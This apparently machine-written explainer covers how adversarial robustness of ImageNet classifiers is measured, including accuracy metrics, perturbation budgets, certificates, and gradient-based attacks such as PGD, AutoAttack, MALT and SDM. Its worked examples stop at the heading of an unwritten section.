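# Measuring adversarial robustness on ImageNet: attacks, noise, certificates, top-1 and top-5 accuracy, and confidence on the true label

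## What does it mean for an ImageNet classifier to be robust?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It is adversarially robust if its correct answers stay correct when someone makes small changes to the picture to cause a mistake. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way are generally not robust. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 well-known networks with full access to each one. On almost all of them, the stronger attacks could force a randomly chosen wrong label nearly every time, with changes too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example.

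Robustness is a matter of degree. A robustness score means little unless the reader knows which images the testers used, how large a change they allowed, and what they counted as a mistake.

### ImageNet and its standard input

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, sorted under nouns from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. Robustness research mostly uses a smaller part of it, ImageNet-1k, which comes from a contest that ran every year from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Because the test labels are hidden, most outside researchers report results on the validation set. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014),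 which introduced the VGG networks, did so for most of its experiments.

No class in the list contains another, but many are similar, and 120 of them are breeds of dog. Each image has exactly one label. Russakovsky and colleagues checked the labels of 1,500 test images by hand and found only five errors, but a photograph can show more than its label names. In their example, a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, and a program cannot determine which one the annotators meant. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image. By that measure, the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error rate at about 5%. The organisers then retired the classification contest, but the images stayed in use as a test set.

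The photographs come in many sizes, while a network usually takes a fixed square. Researchers usually resize the image to 256 pixels, cut out the central 224 by 224, and normalise the result by subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. The crop has three colour channels, so it consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1 before normalisation.

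Not every model follows this recipe. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, accepts any input resolution and treats it as a design choice, like the network's architecture. It scores ImageNet models on a fixed random subset of 5,000 validation images, because strong attacks on all 50,000 would take too long. Using different versions of the same image library changed a model's accuracy on unaltered images by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images in 5,000.

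### From logits to accuracy

For each image the network computes 1,000 raw scores, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If z_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000)).

The results are positive, add up to 1 and keep the order of the logits. Four quantities follow from them.

- **Top-1 accuracy** is the share of images whose true label has the highest score.
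- **Top-5 accuracy** is the share of images whose true label is among the five highest scores.
- **True-label confidence** is the softmax probability of the correct class, whether or not that class comes first.
- **Margin** is the true label's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the top-1 answer is right and negative when it is wrong.

Top-1 and top-5 accuracy can differ a good deal. Among the networks that Su and colleagues compared, AlexNet (2012) had a top-1 accuracy of 56.9% and a top-5 accuracy of 80.1%, and NASNet (2017) had 82.7% and 96.2%. The best top-1 accuracy has since risen to 91.0%, reached in 2022, according to the list that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses for comparison. The contest organisers found that top-1 and top-5 error ranked the entrants in the same order, and from 2012 they used top-5 alone. In robustness papers, however,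 "clean accuracy" and "robust accuracy" normally both mean top-1 accuracy.

Only the sign of a margin means the same thing for every network, because networks differ in the range of their logits. When Su and colleagues required a fixed logit gap of 40 for an attack to succeed, the success rate against one small network, MobileNet-0.50-160, dropped to almost zero. Yet that network was among the most vulnerable of the 18 when measured by the size of the change needed to fool it.

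### How large is a small change?

A perturbation, written δ, is a list of 150,528 numbers added to the pixel values of an image x. The altered image x + δ must still be a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1. A norm measures the size of δ, and robustness papers on ImageNet mostly use two:

- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.

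The budget ε is the largest perturbation the test allows. On ImageNet the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Image files commonly store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value rise or fall by up to 4.

The two norms are related by the number of pixel values. If every value moves by the full 4/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is

√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0157 ≈ 6.1.

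An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image moves each value by only 0.0013, or about 0.33/255. A proof that no ℓ2 change up to 0.5 alters the classifier's answer therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to that size. The same 0.5 concentrated in one place can move a single value by half its range, creating a glaring dot that an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 forbids. That ℓ∞ budget does allow a faint pattern over the whole image with an ℓ2 size about twelve times the 0.5 limit, so neither budget contains the other.

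Input resolution also matters when comparing perturbation sizes. Croce and colleagues apply 4/255 to every ImageNet model, whatever its input size, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately. For a model that takes 384 by 384 pixel crops, however, the same limit allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 10.4. Su and colleagues divided each ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels to account for different input sizes, so their figures are very small and should not be compared with undivided distances.

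Budgets can be confusing because they are written on different scales. "4", "4/255" and "0.0157" usually mean the same budget, the first on a scale from 0 to 255 and the others on a scale from 0 to 1. Bunzel uses both scales in one paper, with 4/255 in the text and ε = 4 in the figure captions.

Normalisation can cause a more serious error, because it can invalidate the experiment itself. Dividing by the ImageNet standard deviations (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue) stretches the scale more than fourfold, so 4/255, or 0.0157, becomes about 0.07. If an attack program applies 0.0157 to the normalised values, it permits a change of less than 1/255 in the original pixels instead of 4/255, and the model will look far more robust than it is. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) avoids the problem by making normalisation the first layer of the network,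 so that all noise is added to the original pixels. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on estimating certified radii for smaller image sets, also adds noise before normalising.

### What the attacker may do

The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can always replace the image with another one.

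An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes C(x) for the classifier's answer and y for the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds when C(x + δ) ≠ y, and a targeted attack succeeds when C(x + δ) = y*, where y* is a label the attacker picked beforehand. The targeted goal is harder to reach. If the test uses top-5 accuracy, the attacker has to push the true label out of the top five.

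Robustness evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network and all its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, and sometimes cannot even do that. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. It is also the stronger test, because a model that withstands every white-box attack within the budget also withstands every black-box one, and the reverse does not hold.

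The attacker's capability is the set of permitted changes to an image, defined here by a norm and a budget ε. Testers choose ε small enough that a human viewer should still give the image the same label. Critics object that real attackers do not keep to ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits. Rotating a picture or pasting a sticker on a road sign, for example, exceeds both. Carlini and colleagues agree that this kind of threat model is "highly limited", but defend it because it poses a precise problem and because a model that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Robustness within a norm budget is therefore necessary for security but far from sufficient.

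A robust model does not necessarily categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, using an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of the networks disagreed with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two candidate labels. On pictures made to split a given network from another, that network's answer matched an individual person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance, while the majority choice of other people matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Because the pictures were generated to produce disagreement between networks, these rates don't measure how often networks and people disagree on ordinary photographs. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the pictures, agreed with people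 more often, at 67.3% on average, but still less than people agreed with each other (81.3%).

### Robust accuracy, and why nobody measures it directly

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. In terms of the margin m, for N test images x_i:

robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) × the number of images with m(x_i + δ) > 0 for every allowed δ of size at most ε.

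The model must classify an image correctly under every allowed perturbation, so a single harmful one makes the image count as a failure. Leaving the image unchanged is also allowed, so images the model already gets wrong count as failures, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. As the perturbation budget grows, robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same.

Some papers instead measure the distance from each image to the nearest misclassified picture. Carlini and colleagues give the average or median of this distance as a second common measure of robustness. The two views contain the same information, since robust accuracy at ε is essentially the share of images that are classified correctly and have a distance greater than ε.

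A third way of reporting robustness, the attack success rate, is easy to misread. Su and colleagues count it only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack, while accuracy under attack counts all images. For example, a ResNet-101 in Reznik and colleagues had a top-1 accuracy of 71.0% on 1,000 clean validation images and 42.2% after AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at ℓ∞ 4/255. The attacks made the network misclassify 288 of the 710 images it had classified correctly, a success rate of 40.6%. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives 59.4%, which is well above the actual accuracy under attack.

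The definition requires checking infinitely many perturbations or, with whole-number pixels, every combination of nine choices for each of 150,528 values, which is too many to try one by one. Croce and colleagues note that for norm budgets the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Researchers can instead bound the figure from above and below.

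An attack searches for a harmful perturbation, most often by following gradients, which indicate how each pixel value affects the model's error. If it finds one, the image is certainly not robust. If it finds none, the image may be robust or the search may have been poor. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. The same ResNet-101 shows how much the quality of the search matters. A 100-step gradient attack left it with 46.5%, and AutoAttack, on the same images with the same budget, left 42.2%. Robust accuracy on those images is at most 42.2%, and a better attack could lower that ceiling again. (With only 1,000 images, chance in the choice of sample adds an uncertainty of about three points either way for the validation set as a whole.)

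A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof, for one image, that no perturbation up to a given size can change the answer; on ImageNet such proofs often rest on randomized smoothing, a majority vote over noisy copies of the picture. An image with a proof is certainly robust, but an image without one may be robust as well, because the method of proof may simply be too weak to show it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound:

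certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose a certificate proves that a model classifies 25 out of 100 images correctly under every allowed perturbation, and the model misclassifies another 40, either without any perturbation or under attack. Its robust accuracy on these images is then between 25% and 60%, with 35 images undecided. The two results can be combined this way only if they are for the same model, images, norm and perturbation budget. An ℓ2 certificate for one network and an ℓ∞ attack on another do not give such a range.

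Accuracy under random noise, unlike robust accuracy, is an average over changes that nobody chose to be harmful, so it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker who searches for one may find it directly. Accuracy under noise is therefore not a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is not generally an upper bound either, because the usual Gaussian noise changes many pixel values by much more than the budget allows, and a model may fail on those changes yet withstand all the smaller ones. Only noise confined to the budget would give an upper bound, and usually a very loose one.

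### One image, three scores

A hypothetical photograph of a golden retriever with a tennis ball shows how the scores can diverge. The table gives the logits of six classes, with softmax probabilities in brackets, for the original picture and two altered versions. The other 994 classes each have a logit of −1 in all three.

| | Original | ℓ∞ change of 1/255 | ℓ∞ change of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
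| Golden retriever (true label) | 9.0 (69.0%) | 8.0 (37.9%) | 6.8 (8.9%) |
| Labrador retriever | 7.5 (15.4%) | 7.8 (31.0%) | 8.6 (53.9%) |
| Cocker spaniel | 6.5 (5.7%) | 6.9 (12.6%) | 7.4 (16.2%) |
| Irish setter | 6.0 (3.4%) | 6.1 (5.7%) | 6.2 (4.9%) |
| Kuvasz | 5.5 (2.1%) | 6.2 (6.3%) | 7.0 (10.9%) |
| Tennis ball | 5.0 (1.3%) | 5.0 (1.9%) | 5.1 (1.6%) |
| All other classes together | (3.1%) | (4.6%) | (3.6%) |
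| Margin | +1.5 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Top-1 correct | yes | yes | no |
| Top-5 correct | yes | yes | yes |

The smaller change doesn't affect top-1 or top-5 accuracy, but it cuts the true-label confidence by almost half and nearly eliminates the margin. Under the larger change, the classifier ranks Labrador first, so the image counts as wrong under top-1. Golden retriever is now fourth, with a confidence of 8.9%, so the image still counts as correct under top-5.

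Confidence and rank constrain each other only loosely. A true-label confidence above one half guarantees a correct top-1 answer, because no other class can have as much. A confidence above one sixth guarantees a correct top-5 answer, because five other classes with at least as much each would bring the total over 1. Below those values, confidence alone does not determine the rank. Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. Halving every logit in the first column would keep the classes in the same order but cut the confidence in golden retriever from 69% to about 11%.

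The last column shows that this image is not top-1 robust at 4/255. It may still not be top-5 robust at that budget, because some other change within it might lift two more classes above golden retriever. We also can't tell from the middle column whether the image is robust at 1/255, because the table shows only one harmless change out of all those that the budget allows.

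## How do first-order attacks search for a misclassification?

A first-order attack starts from a correctly classified image and follows the gradient of a loss to search for a nearby image that the network misclassifies. The loss grows as the network's answer gets worse, and is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the network's confidence in the true label. The attack raises the loss by adjusting the pixels with the network's parameters fixed, whereas training lowers it by adjusting the parameters.

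The gradient gives, for each of the 150,528 pixel values, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Computing it takes one forward pass through the network, which produces the logits, and one backward pass, which takes about as long.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Write g for the gradient of the loss L at the original image x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

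L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_dδ_d, with d = 150,528.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δ_i can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The term g_iδ_i is therefore largest when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. Doing this for every pixel value gives

δ = ε × sign(g).

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It changes each input value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Under a linear approximation, the loss rises by ε × (|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_d|), where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th input value, so tiny changes to many thousands of values can add up to a large effect. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change according to the same approximation is the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

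One step can be enough to fool an ordinary network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 99.2% on the original test images and 6.4% after the one-step attack FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

FGSM is limited by its linear approximation, because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and at the edge of the budget the loss may be rising in quite a different direction. The same researchers also trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under an attack that took 20 smaller steps.

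### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The 20-step attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls arguably the most widely used first-order attack. With an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

1. **Random start.** Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. **Signed step.** Compute the gradient at the current image, and move every value by a fixed step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
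3. **Projection.** If a value is now more than ε away from the original, move it back to the nearest value within the budget.
4. **Clipping.** Replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, so that the result is still a picture.
5. **Repetition.** Go back to the signed step until the chosen number of steps is complete.
6. **Restarts.** Run the whole search again from other random starts. The image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds.

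In symbols, each step is

x^(t+1) = clip( Π( x^(t) + α × sign(∇L(x^(t))) ) ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and Π is the projection. The attack raises the loss, so "descent" is an odd name for it, but raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it is longer than ε.

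### Two steps by hand

This example uses a model with three inputs and two classes. The logit of class A, the true class, is 4x_1 − 3x_2 + 2x_3 + 0.9, and the logit of class B is always 0, so the margin equals the logit of A. The image is x = (0.50, 0.95, 0.30), and its margin is +0.65. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.08.

For this model, the gradient of the cross-entropy is −(1 − p_A) × (4, −3, 2), where p_A is the confidence in class A. The gradient's signs are always (−, +, −), so the attack lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second.

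**Random start.** Suppose the random numbers are +0.03, −0.04 and −0.05. The search then begins at (0.53, 0.91, 0.25), where the margin is +0.79, slightly larger than before the random change.

**Step 1.** p_A is 0.688 and the gradient is (−1.25, +0.94, −0.62). Moving each input by 0.08 gives (0.45, 0.99, 0.17). The third input is now 0.13 below its original value, which is outside the budget, so the projection raises it to 0.20. At (0.45, 0.99, 0.20) the margin is +0.13, and the model still predicts A.

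In **step 2**, the gradient is (−1.87, +1.40, −0.94), which is larger than before but has the same signs. The step gives (0.37, 1.07, 0.12), and the projection changes this to (0.40, 1.05, 0.20). The second input is within the budget but above the maximum pixel value, so clipping lowers it to 1. At (0.40, 1.00, 0.20), the margin is −0.10, p_A is 0.475, and the model predicts B.

FGSM would have reached the same point from x in one step, because the model is linear and its gradient never changes direction. The margin falls by 4 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.75, which is provably the largest drop possible within the budget. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, so the attack has to recompute it as it moves and isn't guaranteed to find the worst point.

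### Steps, step size and restarts

If the steps are too few or too small, the search cannot cover the permitted region. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel value that starts at one end of its permitted range needs eight steps to reach the other end. If the steps are too large, the search keeps jumping between the edges of the region and misses images in between that the model would misclassify.

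More steps and more restarts both made the attack stronger on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained for robustness. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the accuracies were:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty starts of 40 steps lowered the accuracy more than a single start of 100 steps did, but they needed eight times as many steps in total.

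However, the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so most of a 1,000-step run achieves little. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs, and the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, and adds momentum, so each move also keeps part of the previous one. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70,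 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search explores widely at first and then refines what it has found.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models, most of them trained on CIFAR-10. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD was stronger than the best of the six on 32 models. It reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, slightly lower than the 54.84% reached by the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest of the six. Changing the loss had a much larger effect. With the Carlini-Wagner loss described below, the same fixed-step version reduced average accuracy to 50.42%.

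### Which loss should the attack raise?

Cross-entropy measures confidence in the true label, but a model misclassifies an image only when another class has a higher probability than the true label. A search can therefore raise the cross-entropy without getting closer to a misclassification. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one picture and a ten-class model. In the first version, the true label had a probability of 30.25% and the next most likely class had 20.24%. In the second, the true label had 34.74%, but another class had 57.45%. The first had the higher cross-entropy (1.196 against 1.057), but the model misclassified only the second.

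The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss avoids this mismatch. It is the margin with its sign reversed:

CW = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y.

It is positive exactly when the top-1 answer is wrong.

Both losses depend on the scale of the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i∇z_i,

which shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1. Multiplying all logits by 100 would not change a single answer, but it would turn a margin of 1.5 into 150. The runner-up's probability would then be at most about e^(−150), or 10^(−65), which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use. The computer would round the whole gradient to zero, and the attack would not move at all. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although harmful perturbations still exist.

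Croce and Hein found a case of this on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 0.031. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered one model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while a version with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%. That loss was a targeted form of their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), whose basic form is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the top and the bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. For a correctly classified image it lies between −1 and 0.

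The table compares the losses on the golden retriever from the previous section. The last column uses the original picture but halves all its logits. The bottom row shows the probability margin, which a more recent attack uses. This margin is the highest wrong-class probability minus the true label's probability.

| Loss | Original | ℓ∞ change of 1/255 | ℓ∞ change of 4/255 | Original, logits halved |
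|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.37 | 0.97 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| CW | −1.5 | −0.2 | +1.8 | −0.75 |
| DLR | −0.60 | −0.18 | +1.13 | −0.60 |
| Probability margin | −0.54 | −0.07 | +0.45 | −0.06 |

Only the 4/255 change causes a misclassification, and the last three losses are positive only for that change. Halving the logits raises the cross-entropy almost as much as the 4/255 change does, although the prediction stays correct. DLR is the only loss that does not change when the logits are halved.

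In Croce and Hein's comparison, attacks with the CW and DLR losses were about equally strong on average. On some models, however, the CW attacks were much weaker, leaving accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than the DLR attacks did. CW never outperformed DLR by more than 5 points, so the main advantage of DLR is that its largest shortfalls are smaller.

### Choosing a target among 1,000 classes

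Testers can also use targeted attacks to measure ordinary top-1 robustness, by running the attack with several target classes and counting the image as misclassified if any attempt succeeds.

This is often better than a single untargeted search. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, explain the difference by comparing the gradients of the two losses. Untargeted cross-entropy raises the score of every wrong class in proportion to its probability, so the search may not concentrate on any one. Targeted cross-entropy concentrates on one class but ignores the other wrong classes.

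Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted attacks on a robust ImageNet model with 63.4% clean accuracy, using 1,000 validation images and an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. Untargeted Auto-PGD reduced accuracy only to 32.0% with the DLR loss, even with five restarts, and to 31.0% with cross-entropy. Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, which tried nine target classes in turn, reduced it to 27.7%. On this model, DLR therefore outperformed cross-entropy only when the attack was targeted.

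Croce and Hein attack only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, because trying every target would take a lot of computation. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image. A 100-step attack on each class, with one forward and one backward pass per step, would take 199,800 passes per image, or about a billion for the 5,000 images that the RobustBench leaderboard uses. Nine targets take 1,800 passes per image, or 9 million in all. The attack can miss a misclassification that it would have found by targeting one of the other 990 classes.

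### Does PGD stand for every first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues argued that a network that withstands PGD should withstand every attack that relies on gradients. They began with adversarial training, which means training a network on images that an attack perturbs during training. They wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

find the parameters θ that minimise the average over images of max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y).

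The attacker tries to find the inner maximum. A network whose loss is low even there is robust, but the training only works if the attack comes close to finding that maximum. There was no obvious reason to expect the attack to do so, because the loss surface of a neural network has many separate peaks.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The peaks in the loss that these runs found were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the directions between them were typically close to perpendicular. Yet the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The paper argues that other gradient-based searches are therefore unlikely to find a much higher loss. Its robust networks also held up against a range of other attacks.

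Mądry and colleagues presented this as a conjecture and noted that isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist. Later papers often state it more strongly. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) describes a network trained with PGD as "robust to any first-order attack", and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) summarises the argument as showing that PGD reliably approximates the worst case.

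The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It comes from small images with ten classes, and it concerns cross-entropy, which can be high even when the network classifies the image correctly. Peaks of equal height may therefore differ in whether they cause a misclassification. A poor step size or a vanishing gradient can also stop a PGD run well below the peaks. Croce and Hein's attacks lowered the reported accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from 47.04% to 44.04% at ℓ∞ 8/255.

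The conjecture also does not cover attacks that use no gradients. One of these, Square Attack, left the robust MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues with 88.56% accuracy at ℓ∞ 0.3, while both versions of Auto-PGD left it with 90.57%. The difference was much larger on a CIFAR-10 model whose output jumps as the input changes. At ℓ∞ 0.031, Square Attack left that model with 20.44% accuracy, compared with 32.34% for the better version of Auto-PGD. A longer run of Square Attack, on 500 images, left 8.0%.

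### AutoAttack

Because different attacks fail on different models, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack.

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** makes one untargeted run of 100 steps.
- **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR** makes a run of 100 steps for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- **Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary attack) looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, instead of the highest loss within a budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the true class and a target as flat and uses that approximation to move towards it. It also runs for 100 steps on each of nine targets. The untargeted version would need the gradients of all 1,000 logits at every step, which is too expensive for ImageNet.
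- **Square Attack** makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring it closer to a mistake. It submits up to 5,000 altered images and looks only at the scores.

An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. The table gives the accuracy of two robust ImageNet models, one trained for each norm, after each attack on 1,000 validation images. The pass counts per image are for a full run and come from *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024).

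| Attack | Passes | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.4% | 55.3% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 200 | 31.0% | 31.5% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 1,800 | 27.7% | 28.3% |
| Targeted FAB | 2,727 | 28.4% | 28.5% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 46.8% | 46.6% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 9,727 | 27.6% | 28.3% |

The accuracies reported earlier for these models were 33.38% and 35.09%. The targeted Auto-PGD attack finds nearly all of the misclassifications that AutoAttack finds here. The other three attacks together fooled the ℓ∞ model on only one more image in 1,000, and Square Attack accounts for over half of the passes.

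Running all four attacks is useful mainly because any one of them can do poorly on a particular model. Across 49 models on four image sets, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fell short of the best attack on the same model by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR fell short always by less than 12. AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the figure the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 models, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. All its settings are fixed in advance, so developers cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

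### Stronger and cheaper attacks since 2024

**MALT** changes how the attack chooses its nine targets. The class with the second-highest logit isn't necessarily the easiest to reach, because the gap between two logits may close slowly or quickly as the image changes. Melamed and colleagues rank each candidate class j against the predicted class ℓ by

(z_ℓ − z_j) / ‖∇z_ℓ − ∇z_j‖

and attack the nine classes with the smallest values. The top of the fraction is the gap to close, and the bottom is the fastest rate at which a change to the image can close it. Suppose the retriever's lead of 1.5 over Labrador closes at a rate of 2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, and its lead of 4.0 over tennis ball closes at a rate of 8. The boundary with Labrador is then 0.75 away and the boundary with tennis ball only 0.5 away, although tennis ball has a much lower logit.

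For a linear classifier, this ranking finds the closest boundary exactly in the ℓ2 norm. Melamed and colleagues prove that certain two-layer networks are nearly linear over the relevant distances, but the evidence for the deep networks used on ImageNet is experimental. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the exact linear calculation would divide by the sum of the absolute gradient differences instead of their ℓ2 norm.

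MALT scores the 100 classes with the highest logits, which takes 100 backward passes, and then runs targeted Auto-PGD on the best nine. It uses 1,900 passes in total, about a fifth of AutoAttack's 9,727, and its measured running time on ImageNet was also five times shorter. On the robust ImageNet models that Melamed and colleagues tested, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on several more. In two of their examples, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack's targeted attacks would not have tried them.

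**The probability margin attack** of Xie and colleagues keeps the search untargeted and changes the loss to p_max − p_y, where p_max is the highest probability among the wrong classes. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the two cross-entropy gradients:

p_y × (untargeted gradient) + p_max × (gradient targeted at the leading wrong class).

As the leading wrong class gains probability, the second term gets more weight, and the search concentrates on that class. In the first of two stages, typically 25 of 100 steps, the attack either raises p_max or lowers p_y, alternating between restarts. In the second, it raises the full difference. Within each stage, the step size shrinks smoothly from 2ε to zero.

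Xie and colleagues tested it on 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench at ℓ∞ 4/255 and found it consistently stronger than earlier single attacks. One run of 100 steps takes about 200 passes, roughly a fiftieth as many as a full AutoAttack run. This let them test ImageNet models on a million images from a collection of captioned web pictures, where AutoAttack would need nearly 10 billion passes per model. Because the loss uses probabilities, its gradient vanishes when p_y is very close to 1, a problem it shares with cross-entropy.

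**SDM** (sequential difference maximisation) also tries to maximise p_max − p_y, but does so in stages. The first stage only lowers the true label's probability. Each later stage also lowers the probability of one of the other high-ranking classes, so that more of the probability goes to the leading wrong class. A run of 100 steps has two cycles of five stages, with ten steps per stage.

Liu and colleagues tested SDM on six ImageNet models at ℓ∞ 8/255, twice the usual budget, so their figures should not be set beside results at 4/255. They report success rates that include the images each model already gets wrong, which means that subtracting a rate from 100% gives the accuracy under attack. SDM left 1.24 points less accuracy than Auto-PGD on average. On Swin-L, the only model on which they also ran AutoAttack, the accuracies were:

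| Attack on Swin-L, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.62% |
| PGD | 32.68% |
| Auto-PGD | 31.95% |
| SDM | 29.69% |
| AutoAttack | 29.48% |

SDM's advantage on ImageNet is speed. On this model, it took 3.12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 111.92 hours for AutoAttack, and was slightly weaker, by 0.21 points.

SDM's settings also need more care than AutoAttack's. Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by trial on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. They reused some of these models in their main comparison, which may overstate SDM's performance there. They acknowledge that the choice lacks a firm theoretical basis and that new architectures or image sets may require manual adjustment.

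## When does surviving an attack fail to show robustness?

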